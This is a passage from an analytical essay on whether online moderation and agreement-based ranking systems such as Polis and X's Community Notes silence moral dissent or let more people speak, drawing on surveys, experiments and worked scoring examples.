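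Lee's study comes closest to measuring this bias, but posts about racism contain both racial terms and accusations, so the study can't show which raised the scores. Researchers could test accusations separately with pairs of posts on subjects unrelated to race, matched for length, rudeness and use of "you". One post might say that people who buy crated pork share the blame for cruelty, and the other that people who want to ban crates share the blame for ruined farms. If several systems flagged the first kind of post more often, and the gap recurred with other disputed practices, dissenters would face a higher error rate than defenders of those practices, whatever group they belonged to.

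## Whether less hostility silences dissent or lets more people speak

Hostility can stop people from posting at all, so looking only at the posts a classifier misjudges misses some of the silenced dissent. Suppose one of Ines's colleagues agrees that the hotel is stealing from the staff but says nothing because of the insults neighbors posted under the last complaint about a local business. If moderators removed such insults, the colleague might speak up, and that gain could outweigh the occasional wrongful deletion of a post like Ines's.

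### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose a platform begins to remove or bury hostile posts. Two hypotheses disagree about what happens next.

| After hostility falls | If calm suppresses dissent | If hostility suppresses dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Who posts more | People content with accepted practices | People whom others used to attack |
| On what | Uncontroversial subjects | Subjects that used to draw abuse |
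| Who leaves | Angry critics | Abusers |

When a platform loosens its rules, each hypothesis predicts the reverse.

Both effects can occur on the same platform. Hypothetically, suppose 1,000 users hold an unpopular moral view, and fear of abuse keeps 300 of them from stating it. The other 700 each post once. New moderation halves the number who are afraid, so 850 people post, but it also blocks some of their posts by mistake. If it blocks 12%, readers see 748 posts, which is more than before. If it blocks 20%, they see 680, which is fewer. The two effects cancel out at just under 18%. Even then, some people gain and others lose, because the newcomers are not the people whose posts the software keeps blocking.

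### People who go quiet

Fladmoe and Nadim's *Silenced by hate?* analyzes a June 2016 survey of 5,054 people in Norway that asked directly whether abuse had made them quieter. Just over 7% said they had received degrading, threatening, harassing or stigmatizing messages on social media. Most of these messages concerned the person's argument, political views or personality. But 7.0% of people with immigrant backgrounds had received attacks on traits that Norwegian law protects, such as religion, skin color and nationality, compared with 1.6% of everyone else.

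Between 26% and 30% of recipients said they had become more reluctant to express opinions in public, almost regardless of what the messages attacked. Among people attacked over protected traits, the odds that a woman had become more cautious were about five times a man's, though this estimate is based on only 73 people. Half of the 14 recipients with immigrant backgrounds had become more cautious, compared with 31% of the rest, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. An earlier Norwegian study that Fladmoe and Nadim cite found a similar gap, 36% compared with 19%, after unpleasant or degrading comments.

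The survey probably misses some people who stay silent. The odds of receiving hate roughly tripled with each step up a four-point scale of how often people share opinions online. Someone who stopped posting years ago, or never started, would receive less hate and so would rarely be asked the question about reluctance.

In *Silencing Women?*, Nadim and Fladmoe used two Norwegian surveys and found that more men than women had experienced online harassment, mainly because men received more comments about their opinions. But harassed women were more likely than harassed men to become cautious, and the gap widened as the harassment became more aggressive and aimed at group characteristics. A platform that only counted abusive messages would therefore underestimate their harm to women.

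Stevens, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,992 adults in the United Kingdom for *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men*. Only 23% of women felt comfortable expressing political views online, compared with 40% of men. Men and women saw harmful content about equally often, but women were more at risk of receiving misogynistic abuse, cyberstalking and unsolicited sexual images. People who feared trolling more were less comfortable giving opinions. That could mean fear silences people, or that people who dislike arguments both fear trolls and avoid politics. Stevens and colleagues measured comfort, so their figures don't show how many women held back.

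People in public view face particular pressure. Oksanen reports that 30% of Finnish academics had experienced online harassment in the previous six months, and that appearing in the media raised the risk. Kilden (2025), a Norwegian source on gender research, describes a survey of scholars in Europe and the United States in which nearly half reported attacks. Many had considered becoming less visible or changing their research topics. Considering a change is not the same as making one, but when scholars do drop a topic, there is no record to count.

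Some people move elsewhere instead of falling silent. According to Fritt Ord's *Without the social media, I would not have had the voice*, the sociologist Hedda Espeli found that some Norwegian women choose forums that feel safe and so become less visible in open ones, such as newspaper comment sections. They may speak more freely there, but people who disagree with them are less likely to read what they write. In *Women's Responses to Online Harassment* (2020), Chadha, Steiner and colleagues interviewed 23 female students who had been harassed online and found that some treated harassment as normal, while others censored themselves or withdrew.

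Hostility also affects people who only watch. An essay on Norway in The Immanent Frame argues that news of the worst hate speech spreads quickly through minority communities and shows them what happens to people who speak back. But people who keep quiet are not always dissenters. *Between civic virtue and vice (2024)*, a study based on interviews with young adults in Oslo, found that people of different political orientations and ethnic backgrounds shared some frustrations and risks. If calmer discussion led all these people to take part, defenders of accepted practices would speak more too.

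### Experiments that reduced hostility

Surveys can't establish whether quiet people would speak if hostility fell, so it helps to look at experiments that lowered it. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) studied 742 people who installed a browser extension. For six weeks, it secretly hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random half of them. The extension hid anything that a classifier predicted at least three in ten raters would call toxic, about 7% of what these users would have seen.

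The average toxicity of what users saw fell by 73%, and the toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. But they also used the platforms less. An index that combined time, posts, reactions and other activity fell by 0.054 standard deviations, and they spent 9% less time on Facebook. They spent more time on other websites where the extension hid nothing. Facebook also showed them 27% fewer advertisements, which gives a company a reason to tolerate hostility.

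This does not support the idea that less hostility makes people in general more active. We can learn little from it about marginalized people, because Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues planned to compare effects only by platform and by how much toxicity users had seen beforehand. The average could hide an increase among women who had been afraid to post. The extension also changed only what its user saw. If she posted about misogyny, she would no longer see some of the insults, but her other readers would still see them, and the people who sent them could continue.

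The drop in users' own toxicity is equally hard to interpret. They may have insulted people less, or they may have stopped making angry accusations. The mix of topics they saw hardly changed, so the extension did not just remove politics, but a topic label doesn't show whether a post blames anyone. In another large experiment, reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), users shared fewer toxic posts mostly because they viewed fewer posts, and to a lesser extent because they were less inclined to share toxic ones. A platform can therefore become more polite partly because people use it less.

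*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested moving posts down instead of hiding them. For a week in the summer of 2024, software reordered American users' X feeds. It scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and moved down posts that expressed at least four. In the experiment that reduced such posts, which 727 people completed, users felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale. They were also about five points less angry on a similar scale while scrolling, but the reordering had no significant effect on their emotions afterwards.

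The number of new posts and replies did not change significantly. Users spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to ScienceBlog's report on the version of the study that *Science* published in 2025. The effect on warmth did not differ by party, but we can't tell from that whether people who usually keep quiet said more. The scoring could also affect dissenters. A post by an abolitionist attacking both parties for compromising over slavery would score for opposing bipartisanship and perhaps for distrust, though it would move down the feed only if it also expressed two more of the eight attitudes.

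In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test of five ranking algorithms with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. One algorithm raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and lowered posts that contained insults, attacks on identity or moral outrage. It reduced hostility between parties by 0.042 standard deviations. An algorithm that raised constructive posts without lowering any had no significant effect, although the difference between the two could be chance.

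Grouping moral outrage with insults is a problem for dissent, because if Ines wrote furiously about unpaid work, this algorithm might treat her post much like the abuse she received for it. Stray and colleagues write that they want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it. But their main results concern feelings, trust and platform use, and can't show whether fewer people saw accusations that deserved an answer.

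In a 2017 study that *X-pressing Intimacy* cites, Chandrasekharan and colleagues examined Reddit's closure of two forums, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racism. More of the forums' users left Reddit than expected, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. This supports the prediction that abusers leave or change, but it doesn't show whether fat or Black users then posted more, because the researchers were tracking the abusers.

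A better test would vary the rules for whole discussion groups, so that everyone in a group experienced the same change. Researchers could then count how many people of each background posted for the first time, and how often they criticized something that most of the group accepted.

### After Twitter and Meta loosened their rules

Elon Musk bought Twitter on October 27, 2022. The company then reinstated suspended accounts and dissolved its Trust and Safety Council. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) found that antagonizing language rose after September 2022 and suggests the change of ownership as a possible cause. The rise began before Musk took over, so other events may have contributed.

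More hostility should make people more guarded about sensitive matters. Pal, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *X-pressing Intimacy*, tested this by comparing about 824,000 tweets in which people mentioned their own mental health problems with 266,000 ordinary tweets. After Twitter's sale, people who mentioned anxiety, depression or borderline personality disorder gave less personal detail. But most of these shifts did not differ significantly from changes in ordinary tweets. Only the shift among people who mentioned borderline personality disorder clearly did.

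This weakens the claim that looser moderation quickly made vulnerable people more guarded. The data end about three months after the sale, though, and include only posts that people wrote. Pal and colleagues acknowledge the hidden harm of "content that is never written." Mental health disclosures also differ from moral dissent, since someone can describe depression without accusing anybody.

Chang and colleagues (2023), cited by Pal and colleagues, followed about 380,000 users interested in the environment and found that nearly half became inactive after the sale. This fits the prediction that looser rules drive people away, but users had several reasons to leave. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025), a study of users who moved to the rival network Mastodon, lists long-standing disillusionment with Twitter, Musk's statements about moderation, layoffs and paid verification. Users who left in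 protest against the owner were not necessarily silenced.

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes* reports the drop, but that figure can't show how much of it was abuse left up and how much was legitimate posts no longer wrongly removed.

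Three advocacy groups then surveyed about 7,000 active users, mostly women and LGBTQ people. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* reports that 72% saw more hate against protected groups and over a quarter had experienced hate or harassment directly. The full report by UltraViolet and its partners also found increased self-censorship. The survey comes closer than the experiments to asking marginalized people whether they still speak. But the groups that ran it had campaigned on the issue, and respondents had to compare the present with their memory of conditions before the change. The survey is therefore stronger evidence of how these users felt than of how much less they posted.

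Loosening moderation can mean wrongly removing less speech or permitting more hostile speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had long criticized Meta for excessive enforcement. It hoped the company would stop wrongly removing LGBTQ+ speech and political dissent, but then learned that Meta was changing its rules to permit dehumanizing statements. A platform could make the first change without the second, so measuring the combined effect of Meta's changes can't show what would happen if a company only stopped deleting legitimate criticism.

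### Who enforces civility

Critics of civility rules argue that the rules protect people who are already comfortable, like the Birmingham clergymen, and fall hardest on groups whose posts moderators often misjudge. Even accurately enforced rules can disrupt a community. Tumblr, a blogging platform, banned adult content in 2018, and the ban disrupted groups that had relied on the site for LGBTQ expression, according to research that Pal and colleagues review.

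*Whose Judgments Count* used simulations to estimate how toxic each group would find the discussion that remained after moderation. A platform can thus remove many posts and still leave some groups feeling poorly protected if other people decided what counted as abuse.

Defenders of moderation can reply that users still enforce unwritten rules on one another in spaces without moderators. Fladmoe and Nadim describe hate speech as a way of guarding boundaries between groups and reminding people of their supposed place. Kilden calls attacks on scholars "political acts of boundary enforcement." Platforms at least write down their rules and sometimes let users appeal, whereas a woman has no way to appeal when 50 strangers decide she should stop writing about pigs.

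Rules against hostility can let more people speak, which is a reason to have them, but they can also silence dissent, which is a reason to change who writes and applies them. Neither argument settles how a platform should treat an angry post, because that depends largely on what the anger is aimed at.

### Attacks on people and anger at practices

Moderators can also use the test for softened wording, which is to consider what a listener would have to answer. A listener would have to answer "The hotel steals from us," but not "Go back to your own country" or a threat. Removing the insult and the threat could therefore let more people speak without losing any criticism of the hotel.

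The Norwegian results seem to challenge this, because attacks on people's arguments or politics silenced about as many recipients as attacks on protected traits. But Fladmoe and Nadim did not know the tone of the messages. A message about someone's argument could have been a careful rebuttal or a string of insults, and respondents had already described all the messages as hateful.

Crude language is a poor sign of the difference. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues compared hateful posts that contained no profanity with profane posts that contained no hate. They found some evidence that people wanted more money to read posts like the hateful ones, but profanity had no significant effect on the amount. People found the hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and the profane post more entertaining. A filter that targets swearing may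 therefore remove posts that readers tolerate well and miss those that drive them away.

Some cases remain difficult. The woman who says that everyone who buys pork shares the blame is criticizing people, though for something they could stop doing. If 500 strangers sent that sentence to one of her cousins, each message might be acceptable, but the cousin might still leave the platform. Limiting how many strangers can message one person would help the cousin without deleting the claim.

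### Removal and reduced reach

Musk described Twitter's new approach as "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach." That distinction protects moral dissent less than it seems to. Ines needs her coworkers to read her post, so a platform that keeps it online but shows it to nobody defeats most of her purpose. If the platform deleted the post and notified her, she could at least contest the decision, as people could contest the gag rule.

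Reduced reach works better when the person being abused controls it. If Ines could hide insulting replies from her own screen, she might keep posting, and her critics could still address everyone else. But her manager could use the same tool to hide the accusation. Platforms could limit this by letting people filter personal insults but not criticism, though that again requires software that can tell them apart.

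Platforms can also reduce hostility without burying posts. In the test by Stray and colleagues, an algorithm that inserted news from outlets with varied political views lowered hostility between parties by 0.044 standard deviations, about as much as the one that lowered outrage, but its users reported somewhat worse experiences. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) describes another alternative to takedowns, automated accounts that intervene in conversations to discourage insults. Their replies add friction for the person who insults others but leave the argument in place.

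### Rules from the community or from outside

A rule can help or silence the same people depending on who makes it. Members of an LGBTQ forum might agree to ban slurs from outsiders but let each other use the same words affectionately. A company that applies one rule to every forum is likely to get some of these cases wrong, and Tumblr's users had little say when Tumblr changed its policy.

But local control can protect an accepted practice from criticism, as it did when Nextdoor's volunteer moderators handled discussion of Black Lives Matter. A neighborhood group full of hotel managers might vote to ban complaints about employers. A community's right to set its own rules is easier to defend when members can leave for another group or have gathered for a shared purpose than when the group is the only place where people on both sides of a dispute meet.

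Outside rules can also fail the target of abuse. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that a post about a transgender woman in a bathroom did not break the bullying rule, because the woman would have had to report it herself before Meta could assess it. That requirement may stop strangers from deleting criticism on somebody else's behalf, but a person who has already left the platform to escape abuse cannot easily get the rule enforced.

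## Ranking content by agreement across groups

On large platforms, the number of people who see a post that moderators leave up depends on ranking software. Most of that software favors posts that people are likely to click, like or comment on. Bridging-based ranking would instead favor posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. This could help the woman who objects to pig crates reach readers outside her circle, but it could also keep her claim from being widely seen, because so few people on any side accept it yet.

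### The aim and the measure

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) want ranking to increase understanding and trust across divides, to create "space for productive conflict, deliberation, or cooperation." They do not want to eliminate conflict or make everyone believe the same things. They mention that people may benefit from discovering that others' values are closer to their own than they expected, even if nobody changes their mind. That might help the cousins with private doubts about the crates.

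Mouffe could accept much of this aim, because adversaries who understand each other can still oppose each other. But software can't observe trust or understanding while it sorts millions of posts, so designers often count likes or votes from people on different sides. A productive argument may get neither. If the brother votes down his sister's post but keeps thinking about it that night, he may have learned more than he would from a post he liked, yet the software records only his downvote.

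### How Polis scores a statement

Polis is an open-source program that governments and civic groups use to collect opinions from large numbers of people. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, but they cannot reply to each other. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who developed the software, explain in *Polis* how it handles the votes. It places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike near one another, and divides them into two to five groups. It forms these groups from the votes alone, without labels such as "conservative" or "vegetarian".

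Polis then scores each statement for what Small and colleagues call group-aware consensus. For every group, it estimates the probability that a member agrees:

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

An item's score is the product of the estimated agreement rates for each group. To estimate a group's rate, the formula adds 1 to the number of agree votes and 2 to the total number of votes, then divides the first by the second. The added numbers set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and they make little difference once a hundred people have.

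Suppose 400 people discuss school meals, and Polis divides them into a group of 300 and a group of 100. In the larger group, 270 people agree with statement X, that schools should stop offering a meal without pork. Only 20 agree in the smaller group, which includes most of the people who avoid pork. X has the support of 72.5% of all participants but scores only (271/302) × (21/102), or about 0.18. Statement Y, that schools should tell parents where their meat comes from, has the support of 60% of each group and scores (181/302) × (61/102), or about 0.36. Y therefore ranks well above X, although X has more supporters.

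### A veto for each group

The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that runs Polis, wants the score to counter the "tyranny of the majority." According to its *Group Informed Consensus*, one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low even if every other group supports it unanimously. In the school example, the smaller group protects its children's lunch, which it would have lost in a simple vote.

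The larger group has the same veto. If someone proposes that schools stop serving pork, and 80 people in the smaller group and 30 in the larger one agree, the score is about 0.08. Although the two groups have equal vetoes, the effects differ because a practice continues when every statement about it fails. The gag rule similarly helped slaveholders, because slavery continued while the House refused to discuss it.

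The veto in Polis is weaker than it sounds. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statement that 60% of all participants accept, with 70% of participants in one group and 30% in the other. If 60% of each group accept the statement, Polis's product of the two approval rates is 0.36. If everyone in the smaller group and 43% of the larger group accept it, overall support is still 60%, but the product rises to 0.43. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding, scores a statement by its lowest approval in any group, so it ranks the evenly supported version higher, at 0.60 to 0.43. A minority with a strong shared demand therefore does better on Polis than on Remesh, but it still needs support from a substantial part of the majority.

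### Claims that hardly anyone accepts yet

Suppose the woman joins the discussion of school meals and writes that everyone who buys pork from pigs kept in crates shares the blame. Fifteen people in the larger group and ten in the smaller one agree.

| Statement | Group of 300 | Group of 100 | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell parents where the meat comes from | 180 | 60 | 60% | 0.36 |
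| Stop offering a meal without pork | 270 | 20 | 72.5% | 0.18 |
| Stop serving pork | 30 | 80 | 27.5% | 0.08 |
| Everyone who buys the pork shares the blame | 15 | 10 | 6% | 0.006 |

A dissenter's claim that no group supports scores low without any group having to veto it. The score measures what people accept now, so a claim that almost everyone will accept in 50 years scores as low as one that deserves to be forgotten. People could tell the two apart by examining them, but the low scores keep people from seeing either one.

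A better formula would not solve this problem. Blair and colleagues propose that one statement should count as more bridging than another if it has all of the other's supporters and some additional ones. This is a reasonable rule about agreement, but almost anyone who thinks that pork buyers share the blame also thinks that pigs should have more room, as do many people who don't blame buyers. Any measure that follows the rule will therefore rank the mild statement above the accusation, however the designers draw the groups.

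One measure that Blair and colleagues recommend adds up how much each pair of a statement's supporters disagree about everything else. The woman's statement would gain if a hunter, a nun and a pig farmer all supported it. But her 25 supporters make only 300 pairs, while the 240 people who support telling parents about the meat make 28,680.

A 2015 discussion about Uber in Taiwan, in which Polis analyzed the votes of 1,238 people, had a similar pattern. People disagreed over the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners," which the group opposed to Uber tended to reject, but both sides agreed that taxi services could improve and that drivers should carry liability insurance. This agreement was useful to a government writing regulations.

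Polis also affects how many participants see a statement. It gives new statements a boost, which shrinks quickly as votes come in, and then favors statements that more people have agreed with. Suppose 50 people have voted on each of two statements, and 36 agreed with a mild one while three agreed with the woman's. If the statements are otherwise alike, the next participant is about 86 times as likely to see the mild one, by the formula that Small and colleagues give. This saves people's time when a discussion has hundreds of statements, but it means that only a few dozen of the 400 people see the woman's statement.

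Polis does keep some minority views visible, because it also lists the statements that most distinguish each group. If 20 animal advocates voted alike on enough subjects to form their own group, and 18 of them agreed with the woman while only seven of the other 380 people did, her claim would probably lead that group's list. An official who looked only at the points of consensus would still miss it. And since Polis makes at most five groups, it might well place these 20 people in a larger one.

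### Agreement without discussion

Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, questions whether the result should be called consensus. Connor, a linguistic anthropologist, analyzed media coverage of Polis and its developers' public talks. She also corresponded with Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city. His group tried Polis once and gave it up, partly because it reported consensus among statements that seemed unconnected to him. He thinks people can reach consensus only by talking in person. Connor argues that Polis's developers treat consensus as a pattern that already exists in the votes and that a computer can find.

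This criticism matters for moral learning because a participant who rejects the woman's claim can click "disagree" and move on. In Lowry's terms, the participant knows about her view but need not think about it, because nobody has asked for a reason. Organizers can make up for this by holding face-to-face discussions after the online voting, as they did in Taiwan.

Connor's best-known phrase, "illusions of consensus," refers mainly to an experiment in which a language model wrote the statements. Her evidence about the ordinary version of Polis is thinner and includes only one dissatisfied organizer. Her material also includes evidence that a community can agree on statements that aren't bland. In a 2018 discussion in Bowling Green, Kentucky, 143 people agreed and four disagreed that "too many developers who benefit financially are calling the shots." A call to end price gouging by cable companies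 won by 446 to 14.

So people can agree on whom to blame, at least when the accused are few and most voters are not among them. The woman, however, blames most of the voters. Ines's complaint that the hotel steals from its staff would probably do well in a discussion among the staff, but much less well if the managers joined and formed their own group.

### How Community Notes decides what to show

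X uses a different method for Community Notes, a program in which users write short notes to correct or add context to misleading posts. Facebook, Instagram and Threads now have a version too, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. On X, other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The model behind the program first appeared in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after what Community Notes was originally called. It predicts each rating as

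predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) explain the terms in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*. The first, μ, is raters' overall tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how readily rater u does so. The software uses the ratings to place each rater (f_u) and note (f_n) on a single line, where people who judge notes alike end up close together. The note intercept, i_n, is the helpfulness that the other terms do not explain. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40 and otherwise withholds it, though the full system includes further checks.

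The software fits the model by finding numbers that predict the known ratings well, with a penalty for large numbers. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the software attributes approval to a shared viewpoint whenever a viewpoint can account for it.

As a simplified example, suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and half of them are at +1 on the line and half at −1. If everyone rates a note helpful, its position on the line can't explain the ratings, because any position that raises the predicted rating for one side lowers it for the other. The intercept has to rise to about 0.5, which is high enough for X to show the note.

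Now suppose only the raters at +1 find the note helpful. A note factor of 0.5 correctly predicts 1 for them and 0 for the others, so the intercept stays near zero. It stays there even if 100 raters at +1 like the note and only ten at −1 reject it, for 91% approval. If nobody at −1 rates the note, either term could explain the approval, but the intercept has the larger penalty, so it gets only about 0.08 while the factor gets about 0.42, and X still withholds the note.

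Only 10% of the 437,396 notes that Chuai and colleagues examined appeared under a post, and 30.2% of those later disappeared. When X showed a note, many more people rated it. Raters whose views resembled the note author's became more supportive, and raters with opposing views became more negative. Notes on posts by influential users or on posts about politics or health were more likely to disappear. If X ranked moral criticism in the same way, some of it could disappear soon after the people being criticized had read it.

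### A second line of disagreement

The model places everyone on a single line, which roughly matches the political left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings to test whether one line is enough. Adding a second line reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while a third made almost no further difference. Notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine lay farthest out on the second line, which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as trust in institutions.

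Among notes that barely divided left from right and had at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of the fifth with the least disagreement along the second line, but only 11.7% of the fifth with the most. Most notes in the latter group went unpublished even though people with different politics judged them alike.

The gap does not prove that X wrongly suppresses these notes. The notes had low intercepts whether Andreou and Sirivianos fitted one line or two, so a model with two lines would not publish them under the current rule either. Some may be less helpful. The "trust in institutions" label is the researchers' interpretation of the topics, since they had no direct measure of trust, and part of the second line may reflect region or language. They leave open what X should do. Requiring agreement across both lines would be stricter than the current rule, while accepting agreement across either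 would be more lenient.

The study is relevant to moral dissent because new moral claims often don't fit the existing political divide. Suppose half the raters on the left and half on the right approve of a note about pig crates, and everyone else rejects it. On a single left-right scale, the note averages 0.5 on both sides, so it looks like a note that everyone finds mediocre. A second scale, for concern about farm animals, would reveal a group that strongly supports it. The note still would not qualify for publication, but a designer could distinguish a committed group from general indifference.

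### From factual notes to moral claims

Community Notes is the largest test of bridging, and earlier studies that Chuai and colleagues cite found that its algorithm selects accurate, high-quality notes. But raters can often check a note's facts by following a link, and good sources help people with different politics agree. The woman's claim that buyers share the blame has no such source. If she wrote that a farm advertising happy outdoor pigs keeps them in crates, people who disagreed about pork could confirm it, and the note might well appear. Bridging could therefore spread the facts she relies on, even if it held back her conclusion.

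Even among factual notes, agreement is rarer on morally charged subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos report that X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. Nearly everyone opposes fraud, but people disagree about what counts as misleading on the other two subjects.

Ranking by agreement can correct for biases that divide groups, but not for biases they share, such as the one Anderson's slaveholders had. When people with opposite biases agree on a fact, their agreement is good evidence, because each side had a motive to catch the other's mistakes. But people on the left and the right who buy pork share a motive to think that buying it is fine, so their agreement that the woman is wrong is weaker evidence. A bridging score treats both kinds of agreement the same.

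Bridging has nevertheless produced agreement on moral and political demands. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes work with more than 100 peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. They were Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group held its own discussions before all three met for a joint discussion. The organizers used bridging scores to pick out promising statements, and a language model condensed these into a shorter list for a final vote. Each of the ten final statements had support from at least 84% of the participants on each side, and five of the statements were demands to world leaders.

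Agreement between people on opposite sides of a war is hard to dismiss as trivial, but all the participants were peacebuilders, who had already chosen to look for common ground. Konya and colleagues describe the project as a case study and had little opportunity for controlled comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the ranking and how much from the discussions. The organizers expected unequal numbers from the different sides, and scoring by the lowest approval in any group kept the largest one from dominating, which is what defenders of such a veto hope for.

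### Engagement ranking filters too

Defenders of bridging can reply that every ranking hides some posts, because people have limited attention and platforms must put some posts ahead of others. Ovadya and Thorburn argue that any such system rewards or punishes bridging to some extent. A fair comparison is between the woman's prospects under bridging and her prospects in the feeds people actually use.

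Those feeds also penalize unwelcome claims. Twitter's published ranking formula gave a high weight to the predicted chance that a user would respond with negative feedback, such as "not interested in this tweet," according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. A pork buyer who expects to dislike a post about crates may click that option. Engagement ranking also encourages people to write in ways that attract attention. Ovadya and Thorburn report that people who write online messages for politicians say they need inflammatory language to compete. The woman might therefore reach many more people by calling her relatives murderers than by making her careful argument.

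But engagement ranking can help new claims spread, because it can show a post widely to people who resemble those who already like it, whatever everyone else thinks. Scattered animal advocates can find each other, develop their arguments and persist, like the members of Zollman's ring who keep testing an unpopular option. Under strict bridging, a post that only they liked would not spread even among people likely to agree with it. However, engagement ranking may show the brother his sister's view mainly through the posts that make him angriest.

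The two rankings thus fail a dissenter in different ways, and how badly bridging fails her depends on how a platform uses the score. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest that a platform could include bridging among its ranking goals without losing too much revenue, though they regard the conflict with engagement as an open question. If a bridging score only moved the woman's post a few places down the feed, her friends and some strangers would still see it. If the platform set a cutoff, as X does for notes, a claim with 6% support would reach nobody until most people accepted it.

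## Scoring contributors by their agreement with the outcome

Ranking by agreement hides some claims from readers. Community Notes also scores its contributors by comparing their ratings of notes with the program's final decisions on those notes. If the woman who objects to pig crates can lose influence by rating notes honestly, she has a reason to rate them as she expects others will. If she does, her disagreement is missing from the ratings before any ranking takes place.

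### Earning a vote and the right to write

In September 2022, Twitter announced that new contributors would start with a Rating Impact score of zero and could write notes only once it reached five. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Social Media Today, the score rises when a contributor rates a note that has no status yet and the rating matches the status the note later reaches, "Helpful" or "Not Helpful". It falls when the rating is the opposite. Notes that never reach a status don't affect anyone's score. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian et al., 2025) reports that 87.7% of notes in the program's first four years never reached one.

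A second score decides whose ratings count. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, the software calculates results once, drops raters who score below 0.66, and calculates again without them. The score is roughly the share of a person's eligible ratings that matched the outcome. With 30 eligible ratings, someone with 20 matches scores 0.67 and is kept, while someone with 19 scores 0.63 and is dropped. Only ratings made before a note gets its status are eligible, so raters have to predict the result rather than copy it.

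The program's developers had reasons to score contributors. In *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall that the quality of contributions in the pilot was very mixed. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) shows in simulations that a small fraction of bad raters can keep helpful notes from appearing. Baxter thinks people also have an incentive "to rate in a way that's aligned with your actual point of view", because their ratings decide which notes appear. But one rating among hundreds seldom decides whether a note appears, though it can always change the rater's own score.

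Contributors can do well without agreeing with the majority. A note gets a status only when people with different viewpoints agree on it, so someone who votes with the smaller side on a divisive note usually loses no points. The people who lose points are those who disagree with both sides, as the woman does on pork.

### How a rater comes to switch

In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues model the choice she faces. A rater has a private opinion of a note, r, and a guess about the outcome, m. The rater picks the rating a that makes this total as small as possible:

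ρ(a − r)² + (1 − ρ)(a − m)²

The first part is the rater's loss from misreporting their opinion, and the second is the expected penalty for disagreeing with the outcome. The weight ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much honesty matters to the rater compared with the penalty. The best compromise is a = ρr + (1 − ρ)m.

Suppose an activist posts that a pig farm is cruel, and someone proposes a note saying that the farm meets every legal welfare standard. A contributor thinks the note misses the point, since something can be both cruel and legal. Her private rating is 0.1 out of 1, but she expects an outcome of about 0.9 because most people on the left and right will find the note informative. If ρ, the weight she gives her own rating, is 0.7, her best compromise is 0.34. She has to choose between 0 and 1, so she votes 0, in line with her opinion. If she badly wants to write notes of her own and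 ρ falls to 0.4, her best compromise is 0.58, and she marks the note helpful even though her opinion of it hasn't changed.

Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that if raters give any weight to the expected outcome, the software will incorrectly estimate how helpful at least some notes are, however many ratings it collects. They also prove that the software will classify people in the minority who are close to the middle as members of the majority. It would therefore report more agreement than exists.

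They make the doubtful assumption that raters conform more on controversial notes, where the pressure to anticipate the result is "plausibly stronger". Controversial notes seldom get a status, so raters are seldom penalized for how they rate them. Someone who wants points has a better reason to skip these notes and rate easy ones.

### What changed after October 2022

To see whether raters conformed, Alimohammadi and colleagues compared public ratings from before and after October 1, 2022, using data from June 2022 to May 2023. Twitter does not publish the positions its model assigns to raters, so they reconstructed them by running its code on the ratings week by week. They call the larger group on the resulting line the majority and the smaller the minority, whatever the members' politics.

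The minority shrank from 41.6% of raters to 36.2%. Its members' average distance from the middle also fell, from 0.522 to 0.413, though the margins reported for these averages (±0.177 and ±0.215) are larger than the drop. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the cutoff, the correlation between their ratings and those predicted from their position on the line fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

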